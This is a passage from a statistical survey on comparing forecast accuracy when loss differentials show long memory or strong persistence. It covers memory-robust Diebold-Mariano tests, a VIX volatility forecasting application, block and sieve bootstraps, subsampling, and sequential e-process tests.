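A larger sample gives some protection against declaring a truly worse candidate better, but this protection grows slowly because the candidate's disadvantage, measured in true standard errors, grows like $T^{1/2-\delta}$. If the candidate is worse by 0.1 standard deviations of the loss differential and $\delta=0.3$, the one-sided test with 2,000 observations and $B=8$ still declares it better about 21% of the time. In the near-unit-root case, the protection disappears however many observations there are.

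#### Simulations and the widest bandwidth

Kruse and colleagues simulated two-sided tests on loss differentials with long memory, using 5,000 replications and a nominal level of 5%. With 50 observations and $\delta=0.4$, the HAC test rejected equal accuracy about 65% of the time, and the fixed-b test with the Bartlett kernel about 40%. Because the simulated series are symmetric, the one-sided rates at a nominal 2.5% are half as large, about 32% and 20%. The rejection rates were somewhat higher with 2,000 observations.

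The fixed-b test did this badly with a bandwidth of 80% of the sample, where $(T/B)^\delta$ is only 1.09. The formula above leaves out the effect of subtracting the sample mean, which matters a great deal at wide bandwidths. At $B=T$ the average of the Bartlett estimate, as a share of the variance it should measure, works out as

$$\frac{2}{(1+\delta)(3+2\delta)}-\frac13 .$$

This is 33% under short memory, which the published fixed-b critical values allow for, but 16% at $\delta=0.2$ and 4% at $\delta=0.4$. No bandwidth can recover the slow variation that the subtraction removed, so scaling the estimate back up requires information about $\delta$.

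#### What long memory does to power

Under long memory, a test needs far more data even when the variance is known. The table shows how many observations a one-sided 5% test needs for 80% power when the candidate's advantage is 0.2 standard deviations of the loss differential, assuming the simplest long-memory model and a known variance.

| $\delta$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 155 |
| 0.1 | about 500 |
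| 0.2 | about 3,800 |
| 0.3 | about 230,000 |

A valid test under strong long memory will therefore often fail to find a useful advantage.

### Two tests that allow for long memory

Kruse and colleagues study two replacements for the ordinary test. Both require an estimate of $\delta$, and the paper uses the local Whittle estimator with $T^{0.65}$ frequencies.

#### The memory and autocorrelation consistent estimate

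Peter Robinson proposed this estimate in 2005, and it usually goes by the abbreviation MAC. Near frequency zero, the spectral density of a long-memory series is approximately $g\lambda^{-2\delta}$ for some constant $g$. The variance of $T^{1/2-\delta}\,\bar d$ then converges to $g\,p(\delta)$, where

$$p(\delta)=\frac{2\,\Gamma(1-2\delta)\sin(\pi\delta)}{\delta(1+2\delta)},\qquad p(0)=2\pi,$$

and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The test has four steps:

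1. Estimate $\delta$.
2. Flatten the periodogram at the $m$ lowest frequencies and average it, which gives $\hat g = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j^{2\hat\delta}I(\lambda_j)$.
3. Compute the statistic $t_{MAC}=T^{1/2-\hat\delta}\,\bar d\,\big/\sqrt{\hat g\,p(\hat\delta)}$.
4. Reject in the candidate's favour at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645.

If $\hat\delta=0$, the variance estimate is the ordinary periodogram estimate. For 2,000 loss differentials with a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 and $\delta=0.2$, a Bartlett estimate with $B=8$ gives a standard error of about 0.032, a statistic of 3.1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.001. Allowing for long memory raises the standard error to 0.097, so the statistic falls to 1.03 and the p-value rises to 0.15.

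The normal critical value does not account for the error in $\hat\delta$. By the formula for $t_{MAC}$, an estimate of $\delta$ that is one standard error too low raises the statistic by about a third with 2,000 observations and by about half with 250.

One could also rescale the HAC estimate by $B^{-2\delta}$. Kruse and colleagues decided against this because the statistic is no longer normal when $\delta$ exceeds 1/4, and because the best bandwidth depends on $\delta$.

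#### Extended fixed-b critical values

Tucker McElroy and Dimitris Politis (2012) keep the ordinary statistic and change the critical value. The user fixes the bandwidth as a share $b$ of the sample and computes $DM$ as usual. Its numerator and denominator both grow like $T^\delta$, so the growth cancels and the statistic converges to

$$\frac{W_\delta(1)}{\sqrt{Q(b,\delta)}} .$$

Here $W_\delta$ is fractional Brownian motion, the limit of the cumulative sums of a long-memory series. For the Bartlett kernel,

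$$Q(b,\delta)=\frac2b\left(\int_0^1\widetilde W_\delta(r)^2dr-\int_0^{1-b}\widetilde W_\delta(r+b)\widetilde W_\delta(r)\,dr\right),$$

with $\widetilde W_\delta(r)=W_\delta(r)-rW_\delta(1)$, the same path after subtracting the mean. The user then looks up the critical value for the estimated $\delta$. Kruse and colleagues use the following one-sided 5% values, apparently after rounding $\hat\delta$ to the nearest tenth.

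| $\hat\delta$ | $b=0.2$ | $b=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 3.39 |
| 0.1 | 2.61 | 4.23 |
| 0.2 | 3.40 | 5.39 |
| 0.3 | 4.70 | 7.28 |
| 0.4 | 7.49 | 11.42 |

The critical value more than doubles between $\delta=0$ and $\delta=0.3$, so this test also depends heavily on how well the user can estimate $\delta$.

### Size and power of the two tests

Kruse and colleagues simulated both tests, two-sided at a nominal 5%, for $\delta$ between 0 and 0.4. For pure long-memory series with 250 observations, both tests rejected too often, especially the MAC test, and more often as $\delta$ rose. The extended fixed-b test came closest to 5% with the modified quadratic spectral kernel, which is smooth. With 2,000 observations, both tests had rejection rates near 5%.

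When short-memory dependence was added, with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.6, both tests rejected too rarely at 250 observations instead of too often. This is probably because short-memory dependence biases the local Whittle estimate of $\delta$ upward, so the tests correct for more long memory than is present. A bias-corrected estimator of $\delta$ reduced the problem but lowered power.

At $\delta=0.2$ the MAC test had the most power, and the fixed-b test with the smooth kernel had the least. Part of the MAC test's lead came from rejecting a true null too often, but some of it remained after adjusting for size with $\delta$ treated as known. When the series had short memory, using a robust test reduced power only modestly at 250 observations.

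For the fixed-b test, they suggest $b=0.8$. For the MAC test, they suggest $m=T^{0.7}$ for pure long memory and $m=T^{0.8}$ when there is also short-memory dependence. Neither test is better in both size and power, so they recommend computing both. Requiring both one-sided tests to reject reduces power somewhat, but it also reduces exposure to the MAC test's excess rejections.

Both tests also assume that the sample mean is approximately normal. In the unbiased case, this assumption fails however long the series if long memory enters through a squared error, as in the bottom right entry of the first table. Murad Taqqu showed in 1975 that sums of squares of a normal long-memory series with $\delta$ above 1/4 converge to the Rosenblatt distribution, which is skewed. Kruse and colleagues simulated the loss differential directly as a linear series, so their results don't cover this case. The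 one-sided test probably rejects too rarely if the benchmark's squared error has long memory, which gives the loss differential positive skewness, and probably rejects too often if the candidate's squared error has it.

Borup, Christensen and Ergemen (2019), in *Assessing predictive accuracy in panel data models with long-range dependence*, model the long memory in the target and the predictors instead of treating the loss differential as given. They study panels, such as the stock-market volatility of 14 countries. The benchmark is the target's unconditional mean, which the forecasting model contains as a special case. In simulations, their Diebold-Mariano-style test rejected a true null too often, while a test of whether the model's forecast adds information to the benchmark had reasonable size. The excess rejections may come from the nested benchmark, since they resemble what other researchers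 found for a similar test.

### Does the VIX improve volatility forecasts?

Kruse and colleagues apply the tests to the S&P 500, using five-minute returns from January 1996 to August 2015. They forecast the logarithm of realized variance (the sum of squared intraday returns) over the next 22 trading days. The benchmark is a heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which regresses volatility on its averages over the past day, week and month. The candidate adds the VIX. They repeat the comparison with two richer HAR models, one that separates price jumps from continuous movements and one that also allows volatility to respond differently to price falls.

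They estimate each model on a rolling window of 1,000 days, which leaves 3,883 forecasts. All their tests here are one-sided, and the table shows results under squared error.

| HAR model | Mean squared error, without and with VIX | $\hat\delta$ | HAC (critical value 1.645) | Fixed-b, $b=0.2$ (2.09) | MAC, $m$ from $T^{0.7}$ to $T^{0.8}$ (1.645) | Extended fixed-b, $b=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
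| Basic | 0.292, 0.269 | 0.23 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.93 to 1.19 | 2.85 (5.39) |
| With jumps | 0.285, 0.268 | 0.14 | 2.46 | 2.10 | 1.40 to 1.89 | 2.72 (4.23) |
| With jumps and asymmetry | 0.282, 0.269 | 0.16 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 0.89 to 1.19 | 2.32 (5.39) |

The VIX lowers the mean squared error by 5% to 8%. The gain is significant in all three comparisons under the HAC test and in two under the fixed-b test. For the basic model, the average gain is 0.135 standard deviations of the loss differential. Treating the 3,883 days as independent would give a statistic of 8.4, compared with 3.0 from the HAC test and about 1 from the MAC test.

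Kruse and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that all the evidence for the VIX disappears once the tests allow for long memory. One of their 21 robust statistics, the 1.89 for the model with jumps, exceeds 1.645. But that statistic uses $m=T^{0.8}$, which includes cycles as short as five days. Loss differentials from overlapping 22-day forecasts should vary little over such short cycles, so including them lowers the variance estimate. The two smaller values of $m$ are more credible here, and neither leads to a rejection.

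The result also depends on the loss function. Under QLIKE, eight of the 21 robust statistics are significant, five of them for the model with jumps. The evidence for the VIX is therefore weak under squared error and mixed under QLIKE. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2019) kept the main conclusion in the journal version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory, With an Application to Volatility Forecasting*.

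The robust tests can find a difference when the gain is large relative to the memory. In a second comparison, the benchmark is the basic HAR model and the candidate adds jumps. One day ahead, the candidate lowers the mean squared error from 0.409 to 0.375, and the estimated $\delta$ is about 0.1. Every robust statistic is significant at one day and at five days. At 22 days, the estimated $\delta$ is about 0.35 and no test rejects, including the ordinary ones. The higher $\delta$ at this horizon fits the argument that long horizons create persistent errors.

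### How much data these tests need

Coroneo and Iacone chose their near-unit-root model over long memory, although they note that much of the literature treats strong autocorrelation and long memory as synonyms. They focus on samples of moderate size, where the critical value of a long-memory test depends on a very imprecise estimate of $\delta$. With 50 observations, the local Whittle estimator uses 12 frequencies and has a standard error of 0.14. A 95% confidence interval for $\delta$ is then 0.57 wide, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1/2.

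This objection seems right for quarterly macroeconomic forecasts. But the S&P 500 study had 4,883 daily observations and 3,883 forecasts, and with that many forecasts the same estimator would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is small enough to distinguish $\delta=0.2$ from zero, and a $\delta$ of that size makes the ordinary test unreliable.

The case for long memory is also stronger in finance, because the target itself shows it. Kruse and colleagues estimate $\delta$ for daily log realized variance at between 0.54 and 0.57 for every bandwidth they tried. Level shifts could produce similar estimates, but a test designed to detect such spurious long memory does not reject true long memory. Will finds in simulations that this test rejects true long memory too often when the variance changes over time, but that flaw can't explain a failure to reject.

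The formulas for how memory passes from the target to the loss differential assume a stationary target, with $\delta$ below 1/2, so estimates above 1/2 mean they don't strictly cover this series. But the two robust tests require only the loss differential to be stationary, and its estimated memory in the VIX comparison is between 0.14 and 0.23.

### A test for breaks under long memory

The tests for breaks in relative accuracy described earlier assume short memory. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, adapt one such test to long memory, though for a single forecast. The null hypothesis is that the forecast's expected squared error stays constant. They show that the squared error inherits memory much as a loss differential does, and again inherits more when the forecast is biased.

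The test works as follows:

1. Estimate the model once on the first $m$ observations and compute its squared errors on the rest.
2. Find the most likely break date from the cumulative sum of those squared errors.
3. Measure how much the sum of squared deviations falls when each side of the break has its own mean.
4. Divide this by a MAC variance estimate, computed after removing the break.
5. Repeat for a range of values of $m$ and take the largest result.

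The critical values depend on $\delta$ and on any short-memory dependence. Kreye and Sibbertsen used 2,000 simulated samples of 500 observations to compare the test with a version that uses a HAC estimate. The table gives the rejection rates at the nominal 5% level when there is no break.

| Test and short-memory dependence | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.3$ | $\delta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
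| MAC, none | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| HAC, none | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| MAC, autoregressive coefficient 0.2 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| HAC, autoregressive coefficient 0.2 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 11.0% |

The HAC version's errors are small compared with those of the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test at the same $\delta$. The larger benefit of the MAC version is power, which was higher than the HAC version's at every $\delta$ tested when the series had no short-memory dependence. At $\delta=0.4$, the HAC version lost power as the break grew.

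They apply the test to daily electricity prices from 2015 to May 2024. Forecast accuracy changed in all five European countries they study, with estimated dates between late July and late November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Of five U.S. price series, two show a break at the 5% level, both in 2021.

Like other tests for change, the test doesn't show which forecast is better, which limits its use for a one-sided comparison. A user could apply steps 2 to 4 to the loss differential, since the theory relies only on the behaviour of the series' cumulative sums, but Kreye and Sibbertsen don't study this. The test also allows for only one break, and it uses a fixed estimation window, which creates the problem McCracken identified for conclusions about a forecasting method.

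### Recent volatility comparisons

In *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Kılıç (2026) compares forecasts of the realized volatility of the S&P 500 and 40 U.S. shares from HAR models, machine-learning models and ARFIMA, a long-memory model. ARFIMA generally forecasts best at the monthly horizon, and a HAR model that switches between hidden regimes forecasts best one day ahead. Kılıç tests the differences with Diebold-Mariano tests and with Model Confidence Sets, which discard the weaker models until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. In the introduction, Kılıç treats long memory as a property of volatility that a good model should capture, but doesn't discuss it as a property of the loss differentials.

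The monthly horizon, where ARFIMA leads, is also where Kruse and colleagues found the most memory in their loss differentials. Readers can judge a published HAC statistic at that horizon by dividing it by $(T/B)^\delta$, using a plausible $\delta$. In the VIX comparisons, the conventional statistics with 44 lags were 2.97, 2.42 and 1.78. Dividing them by $(3{,}883/44)^{\hat\delta}$ gives 1.04, 1.30 and 0.86, which are close to the MAC statistics of 0.93, 1.40 and 0.89 at the smallest $m$.

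## Block bootstraps

A block bootstrap finds the critical value by resampling the loss differential, so the user needs neither a published table nor a model of the dependence. It joins randomly chosen runs of consecutive observations into an artificial series, computes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. Each run keeps its short-range dependence and skewness.

### The one-sided test step by step

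1. Choose a block length $\ell$ and compute $DM$ from the data with a HAC estimate.
2. Subtract the sample mean from every observation, $x_t = d_t-\bar d$, so that the null of equal accuracy holds in the series to be resampled.
3. Draw blocks of $\ell$ consecutive values of $x_t$ at random, with replacement, and join them until the artificial series has $T$ observations.
4. Compute $DM^* = \sqrt T\,\bar x^*/\hat\sigma^*$, where $\hat\sigma^*$ applies the same HAC formula and bandwidth to the artificial series.
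5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999. The one-sided p-value is the share of draws with $DM^* \ge DM$, counting the observed statistic as one of the draws.

The test rejects in the candidate's favour if the p-value is at most 0.05. A p-value near 0.05 has a simulation standard error of about 0.002 with 9,999 draws and about 0.007 with 999.

Step 3 has several versions. The moving block bootstrap draws from all the overlapping blocks in the series. With 100 observations and $\ell=10$ there are 91 such blocks. An observation in the middle belongs to ten of them, but the first and last belong to only one each. The artificial means therefore centre on a weighted average that gives less weight to both ends of the series, and the user has to subtract that average from them.

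The circular block bootstrap avoids this by joining the end of the series to its beginning, so that every observation belongs to exactly $\ell$ blocks. This makes it a sensible default for the Diebold-Mariano test.

The stationary bootstrap draws blocks of random length with mean $\ell$. Its variance estimate is a weighted average of moving-block estimates over many block lengths (Gonçalves and White, 2001, *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays*). The estimate should therefore be less sensitive to the choice of $\ell$, but it is also noisier.

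### Resampling without imposing the null

A common error is to skip step 2 and compare the observed statistic with $\sqrt T\,\bar d^*/\hat\sigma^*$, computed from blocks of the original $d_t$. These statistics are centred on the observed $DM$ instead of zero. About half of them exceed it, so the p-value is near 0.5 however good the candidate is, and the test almost never rejects.

Romano and Wolf (2006), in *Improved Nonparametric Confidence Intervals in Time Series Regressions*, call it crucial that the resampled data satisfy the null. For regressions, they rebuild the outcome from the coefficients that the null implies and the residuals of the unrestricted fit. For a regression of $d_t$ on a constant, this gives $d_t-\bar d$, as in step 2.

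The five steps take the published forecasts as given, but a test that compares the underlying models at their true coefficients must also allow for estimation error. Corradi and Swanson develop block bootstraps for models that forecasters re-estimate as the sample grows, and they too find that recentring is necessary. Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao (2024), in *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data*, extend the approach to data that statistical agencies later revise.

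### Why the statistic needs its own standard error

Some users bootstrap only the mean and do not recompute the standard error in each resample, which matters for a one-sided test when the loss differential is skewed. The basic bootstrap p-value is the share of centred draws with $\bar x^* \ge \bar d$. The percentile bootstrap resamples the original $d_t$, and its p-value is the share of resampled means at or below zero. This comparison is valid in large samples even though it does not impose the null.

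Bootstrapping the studentized statistic, as in step 4, reproduces the correlation that skewness creates between the mean and its standard error, which bootstrapping only the mean does not. The table extends the earlier expansion to each method, for 100 independent observations and a nominal 5% level.

| Method | One-sided size, skewness +2 | One-sided size, skewness −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal critical value | 2.8% | 7.2% |
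| Basic bootstrap of the mean | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Percentile bootstrap of the mean | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Bootstrap of the studentized statistic | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The basic bootstrap increases the error, and the percentile bootstrap removes only about a quarter of it. The 5.0% is accurate only to the order of this expansion, so smaller errors remain.

The studentized bootstrap is also more accurate than the normal approximation and the basic bootstrap when the data are dependent. Romano and Wolf note that its error shrinks almost as fast as $T^{-3/4}$ under suitable conditions, while the errors of the other two shrink no faster than $T^{-1/2}$. They also simulated two-sided 95% confidence intervals for a regression slope, with 64 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.8 in both the regressor and the error. The intervals contained the true slope 82.2% of the time with normal critical values, 81.5%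 with the basic bootstrap and 94.2% with the studentized one. The last figure probably overstates the studentized bootstrap's accuracy, because they chose the block length with the help of a fitted first-order autoregression, the same type of model that generated the data.

The incautious candidate from the discussion of skewness, which gains 1 on 99% of days and loses 99 on the rest, shows how the studentized bootstrap performs when skewness is extreme. With 500 independent days, the ordinary one-sided test rejects in its favor in 12.3% of samples, those with at most two large losses. Because the days are independent, the bootstrap can use one-day blocks.

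If the sample contains one large loss, $DM$ is 4.0, but 37% of the artificial samples omit the day of that loss. Those samples have a positive mean and no variation, so their $DM^*$ is infinite and the p-value is at least 0.37. With two losses, the p-value is 0.13. The bootstrap test can reject only if the sample contains no loss, which happens 0.7% of the time. When the cautious forecast is the candidate, the bootstrap raises the rejection rate from 1.3% to 3.1%, closer to 5%.

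A block bootstrap can't produce a large loss that isn't in the original sample. If large losses occurred once every 500 days on average, 37% of 500-day samples would contain none, and the incautious candidate's weakness would not show in any of them.

Infinite variance causes a related failure. A single observation can dominate the sum, and an artificial series may contain it once, several times or not at all. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends on that one observation, no matter how long the series is. Lahiri proves in *On the Asymptotic Behaviour of the Moving Block Bootstrap for Normalized Sums* that the usual resample of $T$ observations fails in this case, but that a resample whose length is a vanishing share of $T$ as $T$ grows can work.

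### How the bandwidth and the block length interact

Gonçalves and Vogelsang (2011), in *Block Bootstrap HAC Robust Tests*, study the version in step 4, which uses the same variance formula for the real and artificial data. They prove that this "naive bootstrap" reproduces the fixed-b distribution, so the user does not have to look up critical values. In their simulations it was often much more accurate than the normal approximation, especially at wide bandwidths. This held even when they resampled single observations from an autocorrelated series.

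Resampling single observations does not help if the bandwidth is too short. Suppose the loss differential has an autocorrelation of 0.8 that decays geometrically, and the HAC estimate uses a Bartlett bandwidth of 4. In a large sample, the one-sided test with a normal critical value rejects a true null 17% of the time, because the HAC estimate is too small. Resampling single observations leaves the rate at 17%, because it removes the autocorrelation that causes this error. Blocks of 20 keep much of the autocorrelation, so the HAC estimate is also too small in the artificial series and the artificial statistics are too large. This raises the critical value and lowers the rejection rate to about 7%.

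A Bartlett estimate with a bandwidth of 20 also gives about 7%. The two agree because the variance of a moving-block mean nearly equals a Bartlett estimate whose bandwidth is the block length $\ell$, as Gonçalves and White note. If the statistic's own bandwidth is short, the block length effectively becomes the test's bandwidth.

### Changing variance and a drifting mean

Gonçalves and White prove that the moving and stationary bootstraps work for the mean of a series whose distribution changes over time. Dependence must fade fast enough, but this condition allows the usual GARCH models. The series also needs more than six finite moments, and the block length must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

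The theorem allows the variance to change, but it applies to the mean, not to the studentized statistic. Drawing blocks at random spreads a volatile period across the bootstrap series, so at a wide bandwidth the bootstrap gives the standard fixed-b critical value, with the errors described earlier. The wild bootstrap keeps each observation at its own date, so it is the better choice when the variance shift is lasting and the bandwidth is wide.

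The theorem allows almost no change in the mean. If the mean changes, the bootstrap variance converges to the true long-run variance plus the variance from applying the block bootstrap to the path of the mean alone. The extra term is approximately $\ell V$, where $V$ is the average squared deviation of the mean from its time average. Gonçalves and White therefore require $V$ to shrink faster than $1/\ell$.

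In the earlier example of a mean that steps from −0.5 to 0.5, blocks of 8 inflate the variance as much as a Bartlett bandwidth of 8 does. With blocks of 10 and the same unit-variance noise, keeping the inflation below 10% requires a step no larger than from −0.1 to 0.1.

### Strong dependence in short samples

Short blocks cut off dependence at longer lags, while long blocks leave few blocks to resample. The next table shows both effects for the basic bootstrap of the mean, with 200 observations, geometrically decaying autocorrelations and circular blocks. The one-sided sizes at a nominal 5% come from the average bootstrap variance, and sampling error in that variance would raise them further.

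| Autocorrelation at lag one | $\ell=5$ | $\ell=10$ | $\ell=20$ | $\ell=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

At an autocorrelation of 0.8 or more, none of these block lengths brings the size near 5%. Studentizing corrects for the noise and for the variance lost by subtracting the mean, but not for dependence at lags longer than the block.

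The problem is worse in shorter samples. With 50 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.95, the same calculation gives a bootstrap variance of at most about 14% of the true variance, whatever the block length. The one-sided test then rejects a true null at least 27% of the time.

*Monte Carlo forecast evaluation with persistent data* (Khalaf and Saunders, 2017) also finds in simulations that many existing forecast comparison tests, including various bootstraps, reject too often when the data are highly persistent. It considers forecasting models with a unit root or near-unit root. Coroneo and Iacone draw on this work when they warn about bootstraps under strong dependence.

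Khalaf and Saunders propose simulating the test statistic from a parametric model in which the null holds. Their test had the correct size and good power in their simulations. It requires a model that the user can simulate after specifying a finite number of unknown parameters. This is feasible when the benchmark is an autoregression but difficult when the forecasts come from a survey or from judgement.

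A less demanding alternative is a sieve bootstrap rather than a block bootstrap, which fits an autoregression to the two series of forecast errors and resamples its residuals. *On a Bootstrap Test for Forecast Evaluations* (Vávra, 2015) uses this method and, in place of step 2, rescales the simulated errors to impose equal mean squared errors. In the table's simulations, the forecast errors follow first-order autoregressions that are equally accurate under squared loss, with a correlation of 0.25 between their shocks. The table gives two-sided rejection rates at a nominal 10% level over 1,000 replications, using a Bartlett estimate with a data-driven bandwidth.

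| Observations | Error autocorrelation 0.5: normal critical value | Bootstrap | Error autocorrelation 0.8: normal critical value | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 8% | 32% | 10% |
| 100 | 16% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| 200 | 11% | 9% | 19% | 9% |

Swapping the two forecasts leaves this design unchanged, so the normal test's one-sided size at a nominal 5% is half of each figure, or 16% in the worst case. The bootstrap's one-sided size should be about 5% there.

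The bootstrap has low power in short samples. With 50 observations, autocorrelations of 0.8, and forecasts whose mean squared errors are 6.8 and 3.8, it rejects the null only 22% of the time. The normal test rejects 53% of the time, but much of that comes from its excess size.

Vávra's good results are consistent with Khalaf and Saunders, because an autocorrelation of 0.8 is well short of a unit root and the simulated errors follow exactly the type of model that the bootstrap fits. A fitted autoregression can extend the dependence beyond any block length, but it can't reproduce a break or long memory.

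The choice of critical value also affected Vávra's comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an autoregression over 1983–2012. For the output price index at the third horizon, the two-sided p-value rose from 0.034 with the normal critical value to 0.187 with the bootstrap. Vávra concluded that the survey was systematically better only for unemployment.

### Long memory and subsampling

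Joining independent blocks removes long memory, because no dependence remains beyond $\ell$ observations. With 2,000 observations, blocks of 50 and $\delta=0.3$, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of about three, and the one-sided test rejects a true null about 29% of the time. Using a wide bandwidth in the statistic does not help. With a bandwidth of 20% of the sample, the bootstrap gives a critical value near 2.05, which is correct for short memory, but $\delta=0.3$ requires 4.70.

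Even if we estimate $\delta$ and rescale the bootstrap mean, its distribution can still have the wrong shape. Each bootstrap mean averages many independent blocks, so its distribution is nearly normal whatever the distribution of the sample mean. Lahiri (1993), in *On the moving block bootstrap under long range dependence*, proves for a class of long-memory series that the moving block bootstrap of the normalised mean is valid if and only if that mean is asymptotically normal. The method therefore fails when the limit is the skewed Rosenblatt distribution described earlier.

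Subsampling keeps the dependence intact by never joining blocks. A one-sided version works as follows:

1. For every run of $\ell$ consecutive observations, compute the sum of the deviations $d_t-\bar d$.
2. Divide each sum by $s_\ell$, the standard deviation of these sums.
3. Estimate the standard deviation of the full-sample total, which under long memory is about $s_T = s_\ell\,(T/\ell)^{1/2+\delta}$.
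4. Take as the p-value the share of runs whose scaled sum is at least $T\bar d/s_T$.

*On the sampling window method for long-range dependent data* (Hall, Jing and Lahiri) proves that the sampling window method is valid when the series is a function of a normal long-memory series, whether the limiting distribution is normal or not. *Validity of the sampling window method for long-range dependent linear processes* (Nordman and Lahiri) extends this result to linear series with shocks that need not be normal. *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues) covers nonlinear functions of linear series.

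These results require stationarity, a run length that grows with the sample but becomes a vanishing share of it, and a consistent estimate of the scale in step 3. A related theorem, which Gonçalves and White cite, allows some changes in distribution under short memory and requires only slightly more than two finite moments, but the variance and autocovariances must stabilize as the sample grows. A step in the mean still inflates $s_\ell$, just as it inflates a HAC estimate.

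Subsampling also needs a lot of data. With 200 observations and runs of 20, there are 181 overlapping runs but only ten that don't overlap, which is very few for estimating the top 5% of a distribution. An estimate of $\delta$ that is one standard error (0.09) too low raises the statistic by 23%. Subsampling is therefore mainly useful with thousands of observations, as a check on the memory-robust tests when the sample mean may not be normally distributed.

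### Choosing and reporting the block length

Theory gives the rate at which the block length should grow with the sample size $T$, but not the length itself, because the constant of proportionality varies with the dependence in the data, which is unknown. Romano and Wolf cite a result that the best length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$ for estimating a variance and to $T^{1/4}$ for estimating a one-sided distribution. At the second rate, quadrupling the sample size makes the best block length 41% longer. The result applies to the basic bootstrap, not the studentized one.

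They suggest calibrating the length by simulation. Adapted to the one-sided Diebold-Mariano test, the procedure is:

1. Fit an autoregression to $d_t-\bar d$.
2. Simulate about 1,000 series with mean zero from it, by resampling its residuals so that they keep their skewness.
3. Run the one-sided bootstrap test on every simulated series, for each of a few candidate lengths.
4. Use the length whose rejection rate is closest to 5%.

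The accuracy of the calibration depends on the autoregression, which will generate too little dependence if the true series has long memory. Even so, if the test rejects far more than 5% of the time at every candidate block length, the sample is too short for a block bootstrap.

For a main result that doesn't rely on calibration, a reasonable block length is at least the forecast horizon and short enough to leave ten or more blocks in the sample. With 200 observations and one-step forecasts, the user might choose a block length of 10 in advance for the main result and also report results for lengths of 5 and 20.

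*Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes Python tools that run a circular block bootstrap at several block lengths, and recommends reporting the largest p-value. This is valid if at least one length gives a valid test, because the largest p-value can be below 0.05 only if that test also rejects. However, the tools use the percentile method, so they correct little of the error that skewness causes.

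Reporting the smallest p-value across block lengths would be a serious mistake. When circular blocks are as long as the sample, every bootstrap series is the original series wrapped around to start at a different date, so every centred mean is exactly zero. Any positive average loss differential, however small, would then appear highly significant.

The user should also plot the bootstrap standard error against the block length. Under short memory, the standard error levels off once the blocks are longer than the range of dependence, then falls when they become very long. In the example with a step from −0.5 to 0.5, it rises by about 60% as the block length increases from 5 to 20. It also keeps rising under long memory, by about 50% over the same range if $\delta=0.3$. If the curve is still rising at the longest sensible block length, none of the bootstrap p-values is reliable for judging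 significance.

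## Sequential tests that do not assume stationarity

The tests described so far require the user to make assumptions about how the loss differential depends on its own past, and to fix the evaluation period before seeing any results. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, remove both requirements, partly by testing a different quantity. A rejection therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a Diebold-Mariano rejection.

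### Averaging expectations given the past

Let $m_t$ be the expected value of $d_t$ given everything that happened before outcome $t$, including both forecasts of it. The quantity under test is the average of these expectations:

$$\Delta_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t .$$

The remainder $d_t - m_t$ has an expected value of zero given the past, which makes the remainders martingale differences. Each one is uncorrelated with all earlier ones, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, and there are no autocovariances to estimate or bandwidth to choose. This holds without stationarity or short memory, because drift, breaks and persistence all enter through $m_t$, which is part of the target, not the noise. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) had already developed confidence intervals for average forecast loss, but only for a fixed sample size.

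The target $\Delta_T$ can be positive even when the unconditional mean is zero. Suppose $d_t$ follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and a long-run mean of zero, so that $m_t = 0.8\,d_{t-1}$. If the sample average of $d_t$ is 0.30, then $\Delta_T$ is about 0.24. The whole 0.30 is chance under the Diebold-Mariano test, but 0.24 of it is a real advantage under Choe and Ramdas's definition, because the candidate's expected loss given the past was lower by that much on average over the sample.

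### A running measure of evidence

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If the null is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops, provided the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far. It resembles a gambler's capital in a game that is fair or unfavourable under the null, so a large value is evidence against the null. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that, under the null, the e-processes used here have probability at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. A one-sided 5% test therefore rejects as soon as the e-process reaches 20.

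For one-step forecasts, Choe and Ramdas use

$$E_t = \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i - \psi(\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{t}(d_i-\bar d_{i-1})^2\right), \qquad \psi(\lambda) = \frac{-\log(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2}.$$

Here $\bar d_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier loss differentials and $c$ is twice the largest absolute value that $d_t$ can take. The user has to choose the size of the bet, $\lambda$, between 0 and $1/c$ in advance. In practice they average $E_t$ over many values of $\lambda$.

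The proof replaces $d_i$ with $d_i - m_i$ in the first sum. Each new observation then multiplies the resulting process by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Under the null, the running sum of the $m_i$ is never positive, so $E_t$ is never larger than this process.

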